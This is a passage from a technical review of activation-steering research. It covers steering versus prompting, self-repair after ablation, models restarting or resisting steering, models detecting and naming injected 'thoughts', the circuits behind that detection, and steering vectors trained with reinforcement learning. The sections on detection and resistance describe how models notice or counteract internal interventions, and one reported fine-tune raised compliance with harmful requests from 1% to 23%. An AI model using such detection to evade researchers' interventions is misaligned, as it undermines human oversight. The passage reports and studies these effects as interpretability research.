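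Later work has made much of the rest of the ranking out of date. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and name the autoencoder features, and scored close to LoRA but not to prompting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift to the activations of Gemma 2 2B that also came close to LoRA. Wu and colleagues' plainly trained vector had scored only 0.026, so a low score can reflect the training procedure more than the limits of adding a vector.

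Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by asking what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their method keeps a single direction z but lets the strength depend on the token's activation h:

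h + α ReLU(h · w + b) z

The trained parameters w and b determine which tokens the method steers. It compared favourably with prompting on AXBENCH and on a test of personas. Some forms of activation steering now match prompting, but they do more than add an averaged difference at one fixed strength.

### Is the vector wrong, or does the model not use it?

Steering can fail because the vector points in the wrong direction, or because the rest of the network responds poorly to a good vector. The best evidence for bad vectors comes from Ye and colleagues, who improved steering in the same models, with the same kind of intervention, by using a different source of activations. The effect of answer labels also suggests that the vectors are bad, because a vector for corrigibility shouldn't depend on whether the right answer is A or B.

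A good vector can still fail if the push stays within a plateau, if it affects the wrong tokens, or if the model returns to its original course later in the answer. Heyman and Vandeputte's results support the second explanation.

A researcher could tell the two kinds of failure apart by taking a prompt on which the average vector fails and adding that prompt's own difference vector at the same layer. If this works, the average was a poor fit for that prompt. If it also fails, a better average wouldn't have helped.

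The transplant experiments by Shih and colleagues come close to this test. In their two language tasks, even an exact copy of the natural change at the steering layer had almost no effect, so a more accurate average of the same length wouldn't have helped.

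## Can a model detect a perturbation or recover from it?

An added vector can also fail because later layers compensate for the change, or because the model writes a few off-topic sentences, then stops and starts again. Some models can also generate text stating that someone has changed their activations.

### Compensation by later layers

Researchers first saw compensation when they removed components instead of adding vectors. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, which removes the layer's contribution to this particular answer. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the original answer's score by more than it had before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also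 lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single attention heads:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount the head adds directly to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes adding back more than the ablation had removed.

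Some self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head magnifies the rest by 2%. The logit then falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of what the head writes and erase less once the head is gone.

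Later work generalises the second mechanism. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the compensating components already oppose the head in the intact model, and removing the head lifts that opposition. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components, whose removal matters more once the main components are gone. Neither mechanism requires the network to detect that anything is wrong.

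Normalisation gives no such help against an added vector, which usually lengthens the stream, but later layers can still counteract the vector. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added vectors at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the change along the vector's direction faded over the following layers, so those layers must have written something in the opposite direction.

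### Starting again while the steering continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for recovery in the text itself. They asked five models to explain 38 subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic by adding a sparse autoencoder direction (a latent) at every generated token. They set the strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts. Another language model split each response at phrases such as "Wait, that's not right" and scored each part.

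In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while a steering vector promoted body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

Such recoveries are uncommon. In Llama 3.3 70B, 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses contained more than one attempt, and 3.8% ended with a better attempt than the first. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1% ended with a better attempt. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Vectors computed from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not limited to autoencoder directions. These figures count only explicit restarts and miss cases where the model returned to the topic without signaling it.

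To find a cause inside the network, McKenzie and colleagues compared prompts paired with their own responses to prompts paired with shuffled ones, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two. Setting these latents to zero lowered the share of responses with multiple attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. It also reduced recovery on 20 new prompts. Setting random latents with similar activity to zero did not reduce recovery. About half of the 26 latents were more active on matching responses, and setting either half to zero reduced recovery, so the 26 are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

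Off-topic text can trigger a restart even without the steering vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic text as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Continued steering therefore seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

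How the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared text written under the same steering in three situations. Text with nothing earlier to continue from scored 8.7 for relevance, text continuing an on-topic passage from an unsteered answer scored 30.4, and text following the model's own correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because an explicit correction is more helpful to continue from than an ordinary passage, or because the network counteracts the steering vector internally. Selection may also contribute, because the 447 cases include only corrections that had already succeeded.

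Instructing the model to stop and get back on track raised the share of responses with multiple attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the proportion that succeeded stayed the same.

### Reporting an injected thought

A model that has already written something off-topic can react to its own words, so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can report an injected vector before it has affected the text. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for each of 50 words, Lindsey took the model's activation on a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations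 from just before the question until the end of the answer.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without a vector, it never claimed to detect one. The model often failed to report weak vectors, and with strong ones the concept dominated its answer. In one failure with a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but still mentioned the ocean.

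When a model says it detects an injected thought and names the concept, the claim of detection is more informative than the name. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection, but it has no obvious connection to the idea that someone has injected a thought.

### Could it be a general shift towards "yes"?

A vector might make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by applying the same vectors while asking it unrelated questions that it normally answered "no". The vectors did not make it say "yes" more often.

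Hahami and colleagues got a different result in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They steered one sentence of the prompt and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought there. In the most favourable setting, steering raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 for this question and by 3.22 for factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

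That setting had an apparent accuracy of 97% because the scoring counted any rise above the unsteered baseline as detection. Without steering, the model favoured "NO" by 3.96, and on average it still leaned towards "NO" when steered.

Asking the model which sentence the vector was added to avoids this problem, since a shift towards "yes" would not help it choose between sentence 3 and sentence 7. When Hahami and colleagues steered one of ten sentences, the same model picked the right one up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger vector with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers added the vector at later layers.

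However, a steered sentence may be easy to locate. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to identify which of nine sentences had been steered, using the activation at the last token. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. Even when the model was untrained, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, because attention with random weights already carries some information about the vector to later tokens.

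After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3% accuracy while the model's answers were still at chance. In the finished base model, the answers reached 89.6%. The information was easy for a probe to read long before the model could report it. A model that can locate a vector may still be unable to report on less accessible parts of its computation, such as its reasoning.

### Two proposed circuits

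*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces yes-or-no detection in Gemma 3 27B, with vectors for 500 concepts and a prompt like Lindsey's. The proposed circuit has four steps:

1. The vector enters at layer 37 of 62 and activates "evidence carriers", which are MLP features concentrated in the layers just after it. Different concepts activate different carriers. For "granite", one of them is a feature for geological terms. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, each with a small effect.
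2. The carriers suppress a much smaller set of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. Without steering, the gates are active and push the answer towards "No".
3. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injected thought.
4. Largely separate computations in later layers supply the concept's name.

Resetting the top 200 gates to their unsteered values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered values into unsteered runs made the model report a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the leading gate, which supports the idea that carriers suppress gates. The MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect of any single component, and no individual attention head seemed critical.

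Two results are evidence against a simple shift towards "yes". Removing the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" hardly changed detection. Also, in 23.3% of the tested pairs of well-detected concepts, the difference between the two concept vectors and its exact opposite both triggered detection, which could not happen if a single yes-promoting direction were responsible. However, many gates are also active around negative answers to other questions, so suppressing them could make the model less likely to say no in general. The results from Lindsey's control questions are evidence against this for Claude, but they may not apply to Gemma.

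Reliable detection seems to come from training after pretraining. The base version of Gemma answered that it detected a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not a vector was added. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Gemma could also detect more than it reported by default. Removing a direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Adding a single trained, constant vector to one layer's MLP output raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

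In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the text gives no clue to the answer. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the researchers add a concept vector to one of them or to none. The model has to answer with a label or "none", and the researchers use only the scores for the first token of its answer. Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of steered trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers had selected concepts that were relatively easy to locate.

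The researchers found two groups of attention heads that influence the model's answer. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether it names a position at all. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from an unsteered run, the model answered "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position the model names. These heads attend to the token just after the steered one, so an earlier layer has probably copied a trace of the vector there.

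To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a run with it at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials, and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%. But when the gate heads' outputs came from an unsteered run, the models still answered "none" much more often than under ordinary steering, even when the router heads' outputs came from a steered run.

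The direction of a vector also affects whether the gate heads respond to it. For concepts that the models located more accurately, the main change in the gate heads' keys was only 8% to 22% larger than for other concepts, but the queries responded to that change 20% to 80% more strongly.

Both studies find that the decision to report a perturbation is largely separate from naming or locating it. In both, a gate can block the report while information about the vector is still available elsewhere in the network. In Gemma 3 27B, the gates are MLP features that promote "No" until steering suppresses them, whereas in Zou and colleagues' study they are attention heads that promote a report when steering changes their outputs.

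Differences between the tasks may explain why one study points to MLPs and the other to attention. In Lindsey's setup, the vector is also present at the token where the answer begins. In the ten-token task, attention has to carry the information forward from an earlier token. It is still unclear whether the gate heads feed into anything like the gate features.

### An injected thought, or just something unusual?

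A model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is unusual, even if it can't distinguish a changed activation from a strange prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a "gaslight" condition that separates these two cases. They tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a topic, but do not edit its activations.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reported some of the injected vectors and raised very few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But they also reported injected thoughts in many gaslight trials, where the prompt itself imposes a topic. This mistake is understandable if the only choices are an injected thought or nothing, so Singh and colleagues added a third choice, manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. The researchers conclude that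 success on the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

Singh and colleagues also argue that better accuracy would not settle whether a model introspects. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about its own state. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a representation about other representations, and showing that a model has one ultimately requires evidence from inside the network.

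Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change through an internal route and does not directly translate the change into words. Their controls also narrow down what kind of anomaly the models detect. The models rarely identified the position of the concept word when it appeared in the list without a vector, and they located random vectors of the same length at rates below chance.

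*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes its circuit as anomaly detection, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. The tests on the gates show that the anomaly signal can change the output, which matters more for steering experiments than what the process is called.

### Fine-tuning for detection

A small amount of training makes detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on steering vectors for 500 concepts, mixed with random vectors and unsteered examples. On 121 new concepts, detection in Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the model correctly named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the seven models gave a false positive on unsteered prompts, but Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of the vectors.

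The training did not produce a general anomaly detector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on vectors built by other methods, all scaled to the same length. The model detected 64% to 96% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, but at most 9% of those below 0.3.

In that model, the changes caused by different concept vectors gradually turned towards a shared direction. Their average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41. Adding the original concept vector directly at layer 41 was less effective than adding the transformed version, so the processing in the layers between contributes to the effect.

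Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Vectors that promoted a wrong answer succeeded in 39.6% of trials in the fine-tuned Gemma, compared with 14.1% in the original. One reason is that the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, whereas the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning also lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1% and, even without steering, raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%.

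### What this means for steering experiments

In the expression h + αv + R(α), the term R(α) includes the model's reaction to the perturbation along with every other response of the later layers. If a "dishonesty" vector makes a model refuse a request, the vector may have changed how the model represents honesty, or the model may be refusing because its activations are unusual.

A steering vector may cause refusals partly because the model reacts to being steered. Random vectors of the same length are a weak control for this, because models detect them less readily. Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only when Lindsey made them much longer than concept vectors, and even then it reported only 9 in 100. A better control would be an unrelated concept vector that the model detects just as often. If that vector also causes refusals, at least some of the effect is probably a reaction to being steered.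 If the model's gates are known, a researcher could also reset them and check whether the refusals continue.

Such reactions may be rare in ordinary experiments, where the prompt does not mention injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 steered answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Recovery in the text does not require such a prompt, so scoring only part of an answer can miss the vector's initial effect at the start or the recovery later on.

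## What does reinforcement learning find when a steering vector is all it can train?

Researchers can train a steering vector with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, instead of building one for a chosen concept. The vector adds the same numbers to every token of every problem, so it can store little information about facts or methods for particular problems. If training it still makes a model much better at mathematics, the improvement probably comes from something fairly simple.

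### Training one vector at a time

Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while keeping the models' weights frozen. They initialized each vector at zero and added it to the residual stream after one chosen layer. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program checked them. The policy gradient was based on each answer's reward relative to the average for the same problem.

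Because the same vector s is added at every token, its gradient is a sum over tokens:

∇ₛ log π(y | x) = Σ_t ∂ log π(y | x) / ∂h_t

where h_t is the activation of token t at the chosen layer. If a push makes a correct answer more likely through one token and less likely through another, the two terms partly cancel. Training can therefore only find a push that helps on balance.

Sinii and colleagues repeated this for every layer and tested the results on six sets of problems, mostly from competitions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

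| What they trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All the weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, a single vector of 3,584 numbers at the best layer closed 87% of the gap between the untrained model and full training.

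These scores come from sampling, which picks each token with the probability the model gives it. Always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding) raises the untrained Qwen's score from 14.3 to 24.8 and the untrained Llama's from 11.7 to 21.5. So part of the benefit of training comes from picking fewer unlikely tokens. With greedy decoding, several single-layer vectors did as well as vectors at all layers. Sinii and colleagues suggest that one vector can target the right mechanisms but can't make the model's choices certain enough.

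Vectors worked poorly at two of Qwen's late layers, 23 and 24, where they scored about 21. The normalisation at the start of layer 25 caused this. Vectors trained just after that step did almost as well as vectors at layer 25, so a bad result at one layer doesn't mean steering can't help there.

### A first word that raises accuracy

After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so a vector added there can do little more than make some tokens more likely and others less likely. In Qwen, such a vector still closed just over half of the gap to full training.

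The logit lens shows that the token this vector favours most is "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. When Sinii and colleagues compared token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems, "To" also had the largest increases, almost entirely at the first token of the answer.

The vector is the same at every position, but its effect depends on how likely "To" already is. Suppose it adds 3 to the logit of "To", which multiplies the odds by about 20. If "To" had a probability of 10% at the start of an answer, the vector would raise it to 69%. If "To" had a probability of 0.001% in the middle of an equation, the vector would raise it to only 0.02%.

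To check that the word itself matters, the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. "To" probably helps because it leads into a worked solution ("To solve this problem..."), though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The effect is weaker in Llama. Its last-layer vector closes only about a fifth of the gap and isn't closely aligned with any token (cosine similarity is at most 0.12). It mainly promotes "Step" as the first token. Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped, and under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector helped less because it keeps affecting the output after the first word, when it is no longer useful. Vectors trained on a different set of problems promoted the same opening words.

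### One layer earlier

A vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one more attention block and one more MLP, and it does considerably better. To find out which part of that last layer matters, Sinii and colleagues took the trained vector and added it at different points:

- before the layer, as in training
- after the attention block but before the MLP (skipping attention)
- after the whole layer (skipping both)
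- into the queries, keys or values of a single attention head

In Qwen, skipping the whole layer lowered the vector's effect to about that of a last-layer vector, so most of the extra gain depends on processing inside the layer. Skipping only attention preserved over half of the vector's total gain, which suggests that the MLP contributes most. Adding the vector to the values of one head recovered the rest of the gain, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference.

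As with the steering value vectors in the refusal experiments, that head writes nearly the same vector whatever it attends to, so its effect is almost the same as adding a second constant vector just before the MLP. Sinii and colleagues confirmed that attention is unnecessary by training a new vector at that point, which scored 38.8, at least as high as the original.

In Llama, skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after the attention block again matched the original vector, with a score of 19.9. Attention may help convert the original vector into a useful form, but a vector trained after the block works without that conversion.

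The Qwen vector still promotes "To" at the start, but it also changes words later in the answer. In one example it shifts probability from "solution" to "calculations", which may stop the model from announcing a result too early. It also promotes line breaks and the symbols that begin Python comments.

These tests cover only the last layer, where attention can move information just once more. The best vectors are in earlier layers, and their mechanism is still unknown. An earlier study, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), trained vectors at all layers together and offers some clues. In Llama, the logit lens linked the vector at layer 17 to words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 to "because" and "therefore". The vector at layer 2 matched programming terms and people's names. The researchers caution that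 the logit lens ignores everything later layers do to a vector, which is a serious problem for one added at layer 2.

### How the shift changes on the way

Vectors trained at many layers give similar scores. This might be because a vector added at an early layer becomes, at each later layer, the vector that training would have found there. To test this, Sinii and colleagues subtracted the unsteered activation from the steered one at every later layer. They then checked whether the difference points in the same direction for every token, and whether it points in the same direction as the vector trained at that layer.

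One layer after the steering vector is added, the shift is still nearly the same for every token. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between a token's shift and the average shift was always at least 0.8 at that point. For vectors added at the earliest layers, the similarity gradually fell to about 0.3 in later layers, then rose again near the end of the network.

However, the shift soon stops resembling the vectors trained at later layers. For Qwen's layer-10 vector, the cosine similarity was 0.51 with the vector trained at layer 11, 0.24 with the one at layer 14 and 0.09 with the one at layer 19. The similarity fell even faster in Llama.

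Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect, so being perpendicular doesn't by itself show that their mechanisms differ. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Each new vector did worse than the one before. So the direction matters at a given layer, and the researchers conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms.

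Despite their different mechanisms, the vectors from all layers before the last may change token preferences in much the same way. At the end of Qwen's last layer, the average shifts they caused had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. These averages hide differences between tokens, though, which may explain why some vectors perform better than others.

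### Moving vectors between models

If reinforcement learning finds a direction that already means something to the model, the same vector should also work in a close relative. Sinii and colleagues tested this by training vectors at all layers of one model and adding them to another of the same family and size. The last column of the table shows how much of the recipient's own gain the borrowed vectors achieved:

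(score with borrowed vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

| Vectors from | Added to | No vectors | Borrowed | Own | Share of own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 0.32 |
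| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 15.8 | 42.8 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |

Most transfers helped. The one negative case is less bad than it looks, because the borrowed vectors lowered the recipient's score by 1 point and its own vectors raise it by only 3.

The Llama result depends on the chat template, the fixed text around each problem. In this test, the Instruct model used the base model's template and scored only 3.3 without vectors. With the template from the main experiments, it scored 11.8 without vectors and 11.7 with the borrowed ones, so the vectors no longer helped. They may mostly have helped the model handle an unfamiliar format.

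### Even fewer trainable numbers

A steering vector has thousands of entries. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the weights instead of adding a constant, so its effect depends on the input. Each weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + UΣ (Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, keeping only its two strongest directions. Each Pᵢ is a small, fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. All the weight matrices can share the same vᵢ. With a single trained number, a random change to the whole network is set before training, and training adjusts only how much of it to apply.

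Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, when reinforcement learning trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions, reached 83% with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information the model has to learn under each method. A written solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, and in supervised fine-tuning the model has to learn them all. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is the reward, which gives at most one bit per answer when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

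How much training contributed to the 91% depends on the model's untrained score, which Morris and colleagues give as 76% in this experiment but 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from earlier work. On MATH-500, a harder test, they report that training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%. But in the transfer experiments, Sinii and colleagues measured 74.4% for the same model without any training. The prompts and settings differed, so some of the reported gain may come from how the model was prompted.

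The result is also much stronger for Qwen models. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and it generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) found the same split when they tested TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. With four parameters, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 with up to four. Training more parameters still helped Qwen a lot, raising its gain to 16.9 points with 256 parameters and 28.5 with an ordinary LoRA of 81 million.

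Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced the policy gradient with a gradient-free search. It tries some values, counts how many problems the language model solves, fits a statistical model to the results and uses that to choose the next values. By tuning four numbers, this search gained 10.3 points on the same test, so finding useful settings doesn't require reinforcement learning.

Tiny updates can work outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA to imitate the result. The TinyLoRA kept 84% to 97% of the larger LoRA's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In mathematics, imitation earned about 10% more reward than training the TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning,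 so direct training apparently doesn't use the TinyLoRA's full capacity.

An update this small also has little room to memorise its training problems, and Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If it takes C bits to describe the update, then with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. Their mathematics set has 456,285 problems, with n = 64 and δ = 0.05. An update of 1,000 bits would then cost 3 percentage points, while one of a million bits would cost 98 and make the guarantee worthless. (The full version subtracts a little more, because they measure accuracy on only a sample of the problems.) In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's, by 9 to 51 points.

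### New ability or better access?

The improvement could mean that the model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or that it more reliably uses skills it already had. Sinii and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation. They found that training vectors at all layers often came close to full training on four models, and they assume that a vector can only amplify features the network already has. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, but an added constant can switch MLP neurons on and off, so it could in principle produce combinations that the model never used before.

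The effects that need no training are better evidence. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy decoding raises accuracy from 14.3 to 24.8, and adding "To" raises it by another 10 or 11 points, to about 35. The fully trained model scores 46.0 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding and one extra word therefore close about two-thirds of the gap between 14.3 and 46.0.

Some of the largest gains also start from implausibly low scores. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 8B got 1% of the school word problems right before vector training and 70% after. An answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular LaTeX command. The model probably solved many more problems at first than were counted, and the vectors made it use the required format.

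The size of the updates supports the same conclusion. A 26-byte update can't store much mathematical knowledge, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes reports that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a LoRA trained on only 100 problems to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning can match that model's accuracy, because the base model already has the reasoning patterns it needs.

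Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their guarantee as evidence of new capabilities that generalise. The guarantee rules out memorisation, but a model that had only learned to use the required answer format would also satisfy it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) offers a better argument for new ability: reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole solution 0.6% of the time. If training raises each step to 90%, that rises to 35%. No single step is new, but the model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. On this account, the two explanations differ less than they first appear to.

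Greedy decoding and the extra word leave about 11 points of Qwen's gain unexplained, and a vector in a middle layer achieves most of them. Full training or a LoRA can also do things that a constant vector can't. In the 2025 study, when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned the school word problems, vectors fell 6.6 points short of full training, while a small LoRA fell 1.1 points short. But constant vectors don't always do worse. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in a frozen image generator, reinforcement learning on vectors alone gained more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) compares trained vectors with a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

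The policy gradient limits how new an ability can be, because the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 of its answers are wrong. Any progress on such a problem has to come from training on problems that the model already solves some of the time. A direct test would be to sample the unsteered model hundreds of times on each problem that only the steered model solves reliably. If the unsteered model sometimes finds the solution, the vector has improved access to an ability the model already had. We can't tell this from the average accuracy that Sinii and colleagues report.

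## How much of ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to a constant shift?

Reinforcement learning normally trains a model's weights, which changes the activations differently for each input. But fixed vectors reproduce most of the gain from training the weights in many of the language, image and video models researchers have tested.

To see what a constant could miss, take a linear layer that turns its input z into Wz. If training changes W by ΔW, the output becomes

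(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz̄ + ΔW(z − z̄)

where z̄ is the average input. The term ΔWz̄ is a constant shift, so a vector can copy it exactly. The last term averages to zero but differs from token to token, and no constant can copy it.

Suppose training adds (5, 1) to one token's activation and (5, −1) to another's. The average, (5, 0), is close to both. If training instead adds (5, 1) and (−5, 1), the average is (0, 1), a poor substitute for either. The share of the change that the best constant captures is

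ρ = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + V)

where μ is the average change and V is the average squared distance from it. This gives 25/26, or 96%, in the first case and 1/26, or 4%, in the second. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* derives the same formula for the ideal correction at one layer, measuring each direction by how strongly the output responds to it. The derivation assumes small changes and similar sensitivity in every context. A high ρ doesn't guarantee an equally high share of the gain in test scores, which takes an experiment to measure.

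### Imitating a language model trained with reinforcement learning

The researchers trained five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, using rewards from automatic checks. They then froze each original model and added one trainable vector after each of layers 5 to 20. In Qwen3 4B, these vectors contain 40,960 numbers, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's size. They trained the vectors without rewards, using distillation, in which a student (here, the frozen model with its vectors) learns to imitate a teacher (the model trained with reinforcement learning).

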